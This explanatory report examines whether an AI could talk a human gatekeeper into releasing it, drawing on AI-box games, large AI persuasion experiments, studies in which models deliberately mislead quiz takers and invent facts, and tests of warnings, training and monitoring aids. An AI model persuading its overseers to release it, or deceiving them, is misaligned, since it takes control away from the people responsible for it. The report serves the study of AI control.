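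Nearly all these people also belonged to one small community, where members take pride in following an argument to an unwelcome conclusion and many worry about AI. A commenter on Tuxedage's wins suspected that this made them easier to beat than the general population. Yudkowsky's selection rule partly answers this for the first two games, because gatekeepers who advocated confinement had a reason not to help him discredit it, but it does not show how outsiders would fare. Another commenter recalled a series of games in which every gatekeeper from outside the community let the AI out except a Christian woman, who believed AI research was immoral and refused to discuss release past a certain point. But he called his memory "extremely fallible" and said the blogger who reported the games might have made them up.

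### How the game differs from real confinement

In some respects the AI player has a harder task than a confined AI would. The player faces one gatekeeper and can't look for a weaker one, the gatekeeper can end the conversation after two hours, and escaping by other means doesn't count. One AI player lost a game of two hours and twenty minutes to a gatekeeper who answered every suggestion with bureaucratic delays. But by the end of that game, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones, and nanobots it had designed were loose in the atmosphere. A real AI might not have needed anything more. datawitch pointed out that a real guard might also have to face the AI for eight hours every day.

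Other rules make the AI's task easier. A real guard could walk away, switch the system off or ask a colleague. Double threatened to make the conversation so unpleasant that the gatekeeper would release the AI to end it, a plan that depended on the rule against leaving. DaemonicSigil acknowledged the threat and carried on, and Double eventually gave up. DaemonicSigil still estimated that the plan would work on 15% of LessWrong members and 20% of the general population. Commenters objected that a real guard would turn away and call for a shutdown, and Double agreed that the plan had no bearing on AI safety.

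Some AI players also knew their gatekeepers well. Ra lived with datawitch, and pinkgothic had spent years role-playing online with Tarwedge. A confined AI would know its gatekeeper that well only if someone gave it the information or the gatekeeper revealed it in conversation.

One commenter on Tuxedage's wins proposed defences against the tactics Tuxedage recommends. Scheduled breaks would slow down an AI that relies on a rapid series of new arguments. A second gatekeeper, hidden from the AI, would have to agree to any release, and other people would check the transcript for lies. A real institution could adopt these ordinary precautions, but the game's rules exclude the second gatekeeper and the outside readers, and the AI player can end a break by announcing that it is over.

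## The large persuasion experiments: average shifts among survey participants

The AI-box games tested about a dozen warned gatekeepers, mostly in secret. Experiments on AI persuasion have tested many thousands of survey participants and give good evidence that an AI system can change opinions through conversation. Unlike the gatekeepers, however, these participants were not guarding anything.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. They preregistered all four, recording their planned analyses before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards.

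### AI against skilled human persuaders

In the first three experiments, each target answered three questions about a British policy position, and the researchers averaged the answers into an agreement score from 0 to 100. Software then randomly paired the target with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chatbot that discussed something non-political. After a text conversation, the target answered the same questions again. The average effects are adjusted for targets' starting scores and given in points on this scale, not as the share of people who changed sides.

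The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Targets could leave after two exchanges and were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue by providing information.

The researchers recruited four groups of human opponents, three of them chosen for their skill at persuasion. The first two were 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held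 about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer in each skilled group won £1,000.

| Persuader | Effect compared with control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The headline figure of 13.9 points is the AI's mean effect in the first two experiments. The first four leads in the table come from a combined analysis of three experiments, where the AI's effect was about 12.9 points, so adding the columns gives a total slightly below 13.9.

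Over two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 returning debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the target, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. In comparisons within single experiments, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The debaters themselves improved by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. No individual human matched the AI either. The largest of the 318 effects estimated for individual human persuaders, counting the returning debaters twice, was 9.9 points.

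The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7 points). The slower AI kept its targets talking for as many turns as the fast one, so shorter conversations do not explain the lost lead.

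The designer of a confinement system could impose the same limits on length and speed. In this experiment, the limits reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points, but the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

Among people who opposed the policy at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of the people who switched may have been close to supporting the policy already, and others might have changed their minds after any conversation, so the AI's 16.5-point lead over human persuaders on this measure is more informative than the 48%.

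The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Each target received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

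### Who the targets were

All the experts in this research were persuaders. The targets were English-speaking adults who had signed up for paid online surveys. They earned about £12 an hour whether or not they were persuaded, while several groups of persuaders earned bonuses that increased with their success. Targets lost nothing by changing their answers, and those who donated gave away at most £1, which they had received minutes earlier.

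The paper's main text doesn't mention warning targets that their partner would try to change their minds. Many must have guessed it, since they had just rated a policy and then met a stranger who argued for it at length, but guessing gave them no reason to resist.

Some participants already held opposing views, but this did not protect them. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started relatively hostile to the policy (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those who started relatively friendly (at the 75th). Part of this difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to move. Still, disagreeing with a policy is different from having resolved to refuse a request, and a person can hold an opinion for years without having to defend it.

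The study's nearest measure of expertise is how much targets already knew about the issue. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among targets at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. This difference doesn't establish that knowledge protects people from AI, because the lead could have shrunk if the AI moved knowledgeable people less or if the humans moved them more. Someone who knows more about a policy than three-quarters of survey participants may still know much less than a specialist.

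Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. Their persuaders and targets were also strangers to each other, so the results do not show whether AI would be more persuasive than someone the target already knows and trusts.

### Voters, conspiracy theories and petitions

Other large experiments used different issues and outcomes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues to find out what makes an AI persuasive. Hause Lin and colleagues studied voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (Nature, December 2025). Costello and colleagues studied belief in conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues studied petitions and donations.

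| Study | Targets | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 UK adults from Prolific | Agreement with a political statement, 0–100 | 9.4 pp overall, 15.2 pp among those who disagreed at first |
| Lin and colleagues (US experiment) | 2,306 US citizens, asked how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris | Candidate preference on a 100-point scale | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters |
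| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 Americans, each unsure about the theory discussed | Belief in the theory, 0–100 | With ordinary GPT-4o, up 11.9 points or down 12.9, depending on the side the AI took |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | 14,779 UK adults from Prolific, including supporters and non-supporters | Signing a real petition | 12.8 pp in one experiment, 19.7 pp in the other |

Targets usually receive no warning, but Lin's voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the publisher's summary of the research. Their preferences still moved, so a simple warning does not reduce the average effect to zero. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) attributes the American shift, the smallest in the table, to about six minutes of conversation. The warning probably doesn't fully explain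 why the shift was so small, because the same kind of experiment moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). A more likely explanation is that by late 2024 most Americans had heard a great deal about Donald Trump and had settled views of him.

These voters also come closest to having a motive to resist, since many people are loyal to a candidate and few are as loyal to a position on housing policy. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. However, no participants were asked to resist the chatbot, and they could report a new intention without committing to act on it.

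Costello and colleagues deliberately excluded both firm believers and firm sceptics by having participants discuss only theories they were unsure about. This made sense for comparing arguments on the two sides, because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. But the participants were therefore about as different from a resolute gatekeeper as a target can be.

The new beliefs were easy to undo. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for a theory, participants learned in a second conversation that it had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The false arguments also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote in another of the experiments, so a participant could come to find a theory more plausible without doing much to spread it. Arguments against the theories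 improved the posts considerably.

The petition experiments required somewhat more of participants. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and press the button. The causes included proportional representation, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs on farms. The AI had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade, so participants had less warning than Lin's voters.

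Petition signing rose by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on other actions were smaller. Participants in the first experiment gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation and made slightly more clicks in a tedious task that raised money for it, though the result for clicks depended on a single petition about child poverty. These were real actions, but they required little of participants, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that the effects may not extend to decisions with higher stakes.

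### The number of checkable claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the AI won because it gave more information in each conversation. To measure this, they used an automated system to extract checkable claims, such as a crime figure or the cost of a policy, and check them against the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the AI held to human length and speed made about 12.

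Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 would help about as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Targets' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down took about 12 points each off their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, but only about half as much off their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood.

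The Science study provides a second line of evidence because it randomly assigned persuasion strategies. Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted participants by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies based on moral values or sympathetic questioning did worse than that simple instruction. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the factual strategy raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25.

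Neither study changed the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. Limiting the AI's messages to human length and speed also gave targets more time to think between messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid replies may have left people less opportunity to find counterarguments.

Some of the numbers also fit the theory poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five in total. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Either the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have had some other advantage.

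Whether false claims help an AI persuade seems to depend on the subject. In the Science study, telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive about politics. But when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its average effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The average number of relevant claims per conversation, counting both sides of the argument, hardly changed (12.6 without the instruction and 12.0 with it). The probable explanation is that many true facts support most political positions, whereas about nine in ten of these conspiracy theories were false. An unsafe AI arguing that it is safe to release would also be defending a false claim, so a gatekeeper who could check what it said would deprive it of many of its arguments.

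Survey participants mostly could not check persuaders' claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether targets thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI's accuracy varied widely between models. In the Science study, the combination of settings that the researchers judged most persuasive had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average combination.

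Making more claims could persuade people in at least three ways, and the data do not separate them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims on it. An alert, expert gatekeeper who judges each claim on its merits should be hard to impress with quantity alone, but she would still be exposed to the second possibility, because a system can try fifty arguments until it finds the one that worries her. The escape argument requires the same kind of search on a larger scale.

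Information also seems to matter much less for actions than for opinions. In the second petition experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures raised signing by 23.7 points and let the model choose freely among emotional appeals, concrete plans, small commitments and other techniques. Versions of the AI that participants said taught them more also changed attitudes more, but gained no more signatures. The winning players in the AI-box games likewise credited preparation and emotion more than facts. Releasing an AI is an action, so a gatekeeper who has prepared only for factual arguments may have prepared for the wrong kind of persuasion.

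### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 targets from the first three experiments rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Targets from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the targets gave away.

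More of the effect remains after shorter periods. The Science study found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and News Central TV reports that about a third remained among Lin's American voters. If opinions kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The 14% that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found therefore suggests that fading slows and a small part of the change lasts, although the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. The lasting change also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for most of a year.

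### Reaching a public

These effects are substantial for anyone trying to influence a public. Few people give a campaign 14 minutes of attention, but among those who do, a commercially available AI changes more opinions than a champion debater and raises more money than a professional canvasser. Running ten thousand such conversations at once also costs far less with an AI than with hired people. A campaign does not need to win over any particular voter, so the average effect is the right measure of its success.

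Reaching enough voters is the harder problem. A campaign's total influence is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. An AI that moves people 13 points but talks to 1% of the electorate shifts average opinion by 0.13 points, while a short advertisement that moves people one point and reaches half the electorate shifts it by 0.5. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite an argument by their co-author Ben Tappin that, across digital media, audience size varies far more than the effect on each person, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. In the petition experiments, too, the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, while having a conversation at all made a difference of at least 16 points.

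All these participants were paid to have the conversation. The Science study warns that, in their own time, people may be least willing to have the long, fact-filled discussions that work best. Websites and messaging services also try to keep automated accounts out, and they may become stricter.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A company whose chatbot people choose to consult already has a way to reach them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that such a company could gain considerable influence just by deciding which positions its models will argue for. It would also have many chances to repeat a conversation whose effect had faded.

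Scarce attention and fading effects limit mass persuasion, but they give a gatekeeper very little protection. The security officer's job includes reading what the system writes, so it has her attention throughout her shift. A belief that fades within a month can still last long enough for her to sign off.

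## Experiments whose targets are paid to be right, warned or expert

People lose nothing by changing an answer in an opinion survey, so those who change theirs easily might still hold out when they have a reason to. In a few experiments, researchers paid the targets for correct answers or warned them before the conversation. Experts have very rarely been the targets, and the best-known case did not involve an AI.

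### Money for correct answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 Americans take an online quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some questions were trivia, and some paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the fictitious "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. Others asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed every question by text with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from late 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

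Every participant received £5. The 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with a partner won another £10, as did the 50 most successful of the 354 human persuaders. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They therefore had a vague warning and a motive to be right, but not a motive to refuse.

| Partner | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy after correct advice | Accuracy after wrong advice |
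|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

The 45.7% figure overstates how effective deception was, because people working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Claude's wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, and human persuaders' lowered it by 7.8. If wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer, Claude talked people out of about 22% of the answers they would have got right (15.1 / 70.2), and human persuaders about 11%.

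So an AI talked people out of roughly one correct answer in five, in conversations of no more than three minutes, even though they could win money for being right. But the incentive was weak. Only about one quiz taker in fourteen won the bonus, and a wrong answer only slightly reduced the chance of winning it. Claude also lied fluently, telling one quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and claiming to remember this from a history of science class.

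In a follow-up with 559 people, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories, and used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model, as the persuader. Its wrong advice lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. DeepSeek was no better than the human persuaders at steering people towards correct answers, but it was better at misleading them. This comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

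### Losing trust during the quiz

Quiz takers became harder for the AI models to deceive as the quiz went on. Compliance with Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. Compliance with its correct advice showed no clear decline. DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern, and compliance with its wrong advice fell by about 1.3 points per question. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

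Nobody told the quiz takers which answers were correct until the experiment ended, so they must have noticed something for themselves. To find out what, Liu and colleagues looked for occasions when a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the partner argued for the wrong one. With Claude, overall compliance fell from 72.6% before such an occasion to 60.5% after it. With human partners, it hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

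Catching the AI in a falsehood probably reduced people's trust in it, though this analysis was exploratory. Compliance might instead have fallen because people who know enough to catch one false claim also know enough to catch others, but that would apply equally to people with human partners, whose compliance didn't fall.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI lost more trust because it had sounded more certain. Both language models used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the human persuaders, and qualified their claims less. A confident speaker tends to seem more credible until someone catches a mistake. The models also repeated rhetorical patterns more often, which may have made their tactics easier to recognise.

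Knowing that the partner was a machine probably wasn't the reason. About half of the people with a human partner wrongly believed it was an AI, yet they complied about as much as the others and did not become more resistant to wrong advice. That comparison included too few people to be conclusive.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly studied how an adviser's track record affects trust. Participants answered 30 questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own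 answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

They also varied whether participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI had to talk people out of true beliefs they held with 95% confidence on average.

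| Final question | Correct answers shown? | Switched after four correct arguments | Switched after two correct and two wrong | Switched after four wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

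From participants' initial confidence, Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people in the first experiment, but only 3% in the third, would have switched without being persuaded. In the third experiment, an adviser that participants had seen to be wrong four times in a row changed 21% of minds, which was not clearly more than chance. When participants had not seen the correct answers, the same adviser changed 48%. It did at least as well as an adviser that had always been right, which changed 38%, though the difference could easily be chance.

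Seeing the correct answers protected people from an adviser with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. After four arguments that participants knew to be correct, the AI persuaded 67% of them to give up a true belief they had been sure of, compared with 38% when nobody had confirmed its record. An AI that deceived only on the last request would benefit in the same way if the gatekeeper had carefully checked everything it said before.

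In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. All targets saw the correct answers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 changed 90% of minds if it had always argued for the right answer before, and 55% if it had done so half the time. Human advisers changed 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect past performance to predict future performance more reliably for a machine than for a person. Human advisers may also have explained even correct answers badly and so got less credit for them.

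In the first conversation, before it had any track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start by trusting an AI and lose trust when they see it make mistakes. That is a poor starting point for a guard, who would have to begin suspicious.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Liu's quiz takers grew more resistant without anyone showing them the correct answers, while Jones's participants did not. The most likely explanation is that Liu's quiz takers could often check the advice against their own knowledge, so they noticed when the AI insisted on a wrong answer to an easy question. People working alone got 70% of the questions right, and on twelve of the questions more than 90% of them answered correctly.

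Jones and colleagues deliberately made it hard for participants to tell whether the AI was right. They chose questions that people often get wrong, and the first four conversations always covered two questions the participant had confidently answered correctly and two she had confidently answered incorrectly. An AI that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with her twice and contradicted her twice, so she could not tell them apart by how often they agreed with her.

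Liu's participants also had ten conversations instead of five, and they could win money for accuracy. Jones and colleagues describe no such bonus. The bonus may have made Liu's participants more watchful, but neither study varied it, so its effect is unknown.

Some of Jones's participants had suspicions that they did not act on. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 and 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), yet switched to its answer just as often. In the first experiment, where participants could see the AI's mistakes, they recognised that it was often wrong but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, though the AI had instructions to mislead them. If the security officer were equally unsure, she might keep correcting a system that she should report.

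The officer can check many of the smaller things a system tells her, but she can't check in the same way whether the system is safe to connect to the internet, because she would find out only after connecting it.

### Forewarning before AI

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people easily lose a belief that nobody has ever challenged, because they have had no practice in defending it. He tested this with beliefs that almost everyone held, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who first read weak attacks on such a belief, together with rebuttals, later withstood a strong attack better than people who had read only arguments for the belief. McGuire called this inoculation, because a vaccine similarly exposes the body to a weakened form of a disease.

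Inoculation warns people and also gives them practice in answering arguments. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in the AI-box game had prepared in a similar way by reading his earlier posts. An officer whose only training is an order to refuse has been warned but hasn't practised answering arguments.

A warning alone can also help people resist persuasion. In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the results of earlier experiments on forewarning and found that warned people were generally harder to persuade once the message arrived. But some people moved towards the expected position before hearing any argument for it, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later.

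### Warnings before a conversation with an AI

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested two kinds of warning on 3,208 Americans. The general warning was a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The specific warning added which side the AI would take. For example, some participants read that the AI had instructions to make them agree that more emphasis on traditional family ties would solve many of the country's problems.

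In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, with or without the general warning. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5 after a general warning, a specific warning or no warning. The AI argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly assigned side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

Across the two experiments, the general warning removed 45.9% of the change in attitudes. When Orchinik and Rand included the specific warning as well, the reduction was 48.1%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. In the experiment that compared the two warnings, the general one reduced the change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the specific one by 3.5.

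The specific warning therefore added little, if anything, probably because anyone can tell which side an AI is on from its first message. But each of those reductions had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful difference. It also did not test other specific information that might help a gatekeeper, such as what the AI stands to gain or which claims it is likely to invent.

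The percentages may somewhat understate how much the warning protected people. People who give an extreme answer once often give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has talked to them. Because the AI usually argued towards the other side, this drift would look like persuasion. Suppose attitudes changed by 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and 2 points of each change were drift. The warning would have removed half of the measured change but two-thirds of the real persuasion. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the overall changes are not clean estimates of persuasion, although the comparison between warned and unwarned people is sound.

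These participants had no reason to refuse, so knowing that manipulation was possible was enough to halve the average change. People with something to lose might make more use of the same warning. The warning had no detectable effect on trust in generative AI in general, which suggests that participants discounted what this AI said without turning against the technology. The paper had not been peer reviewed as of September 2026.

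The halving is an average, so the warning may not have protected some people at all. Political questions also tend to have good arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently when the persuader argues for something false.

### Training and live warnings

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a more demanding kind of preparation, a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic in which users play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between acceptable responses by which earns the higher reward. They also produce persuasive messages and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal information.

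The researchers assigned 274 Americans to this tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with an AI built on GPT-4o that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial reduced the AI's odds of success by 42% across the three tasks. In the video group, 32.4% of the people asked for money for no particular cause agreed to pay. If the 42% reduction in odds applied to that task, the tutorial would lower that share to about 22%.

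This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the written warnings. With the margin of error included, the same calculation gives a range of 14% to 32%, and the upper end would mean almost no protection. Participants also knew that the payments were simulated, although the researchers asked them to act as if the money were real. People may give away pretend money more readily than their savings, or may see less need for caution.

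It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. Participants who took it scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but higher scorers were no better at resisting. The tutorial lowered the success rate for the charity and the hotel as well as for the pointless request, so it seems to have made people generally more resistant. That would be a drawback for a company that wants customers to accept good recommendations, but it matters less for a gatekeeper whose only job is to refuse.

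*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI that privately alerted people to signs of manipulation during a conversation. An AI with a hidden goal steered 65.4% of decisions without the alerts and 30.4% with them.

Training could also teach people to recognise particular tactics. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues coded in the AI's opening messages, only flattery predicted success, even after they accounted for what the target had already said. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may just have been more common in conversations that were already going well. GPT-5 also flattered much less than GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive, so a gatekeeper who watched only for compliments would miss much of the persuasion.

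### Experts as targets

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, is the closest thing to a large test of expert targets. It included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI and biological risk. Over several months they estimated the chances of catastrophes, first alone and then in teams that argued about their answers. They could earn money for persuading one another.

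Few of these well-informed participants changed their minds much, despite months of argument and the offer of money for success. Afterwards, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, roughly eight times the superforecasters' median of about 0.4%.

No AI took part, and the human experts may have used arguments that everyone had already heard. The participants were also estimating the probability of distant events rather than acting as gatekeepers, and nobody could yet prove them wrong. Their firmness does suggest that informed people can listen to opposing arguments for months without changing their minds. But holding firm doesn't always show good judgement, since at least one of the two groups was probably far from a reasonable estimate throughout.

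The quiz experiments come closer to testing expert targets against an AI, because some of their participants knew the right answer. In Liu's quiz, people followed Claude's wrong advice 45.7% of the time. That figure falls to 40.0% without the forecasts, which nobody could answer from memory, and rises to 50.2% if the twelve easiest questions are left out instead. Both changes suggest that people were harder to mislead when they could know the answer.

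Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled 677 cases of disagreement with an AI across their four experiments. Their model predicts that, among people who were right, the AI would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who were wrong, confidence made much less difference, with predicted rates of 83% and 77%. Confidence therefore seems to have helped people resist the AI mainly when they were right, presumably because those who understood the answer could see what was wrong with the AI's case.

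Even so, 60% is a high rate for people who were nearly certain and right. Most were students or online workers, and many people find the questions counterintuitive. A participant may have picked the correct answer from a vague memory of school physics and been unable to defend it when the AI argued against it. A physicist who could work out the answer from first principles would be much better able to defend it.

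A target who can settle a question with a short proof is very hard to persuade of a wrong answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the participant has to say when it was half the size it reached on day ten. The answer is day nine, since one more doubling gives the full size. AI advisers instructed to argue for day five gave up that position in 54% of conversations.

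That weakness may be disappearing. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, whereas earlier advisers conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer to the same set of questions. The researchers had removed the sourdough question by then, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 would have conceded on it. Few questions about the safety of a complex system have a proof as short as the one for the sourdough question.

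### Which combinations researchers have tested

| Targets | Motive | Warning | Expertise | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's quiz takers | To be right, for a possible £10 | Advice may be unhelpful | General knowledge | AI or human |
| Jones's participants | No bonus described | Adviser may be wrong | Some sure of the right answer | AI or human |
| Orchinik and Rand's participants | None provided | General or specific | None required | AI |
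| Fan's participants | Simulated money | General training | None required | AI |
| Tournament participants | Prizes, including for persuading others | Knew others would argue | Specialists and top forecasters | Human |
| AI-box gatekeepers | To refuse, usually for small stakes | Knew the other player's goal | Mostly part of the role | Human |

In the experiments with AI persuaders, targets received either a modest reward for accuracy and a vague warning, or a clear warning and no reward. No experiment gave targets a strong reason to refuse regardless of the arguments they heard, and none used professionals guarding something in their own field. An AI has therefore not been tested against targets with a warning, a motive to refuse and expertise all at once.

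Multiplying the separate results would not reliably fill this gap, because the three defences may not work independently. If each independently halved a persuader's chance of success, an eighth of the original chance would remain, but if all three protected the same people, half would remain. The defences could also strengthen one another, because people need both a reason to check and the expertise to do it. An engineer who trusts the system may never look for a flaw she is qualified to find, so warning her to expect deception could protect her far more than it protected anyone in these experiments.

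## Real attempts to win over a reviewer or an employee

People regularly have to decide whether to accept a stranger's code or send a large payment, and sometimes the person asking is deceiving them. The documented cases are too few and varied to give a success rate, but the targets, unlike the quiz takers, had real responsibilities and could do harm by deciding wrongly. In one case, from July 2026, the persuader was an AI agent, a system that works through a task over many steps with little supervision.

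### The student who found the malicious code

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied for more than 20 internships and had got none. To improve his CV, he looked for projects to help with on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Many of these projects are open source, so anyone may read the code and propose changes. A maintainer decides which changes to accept.

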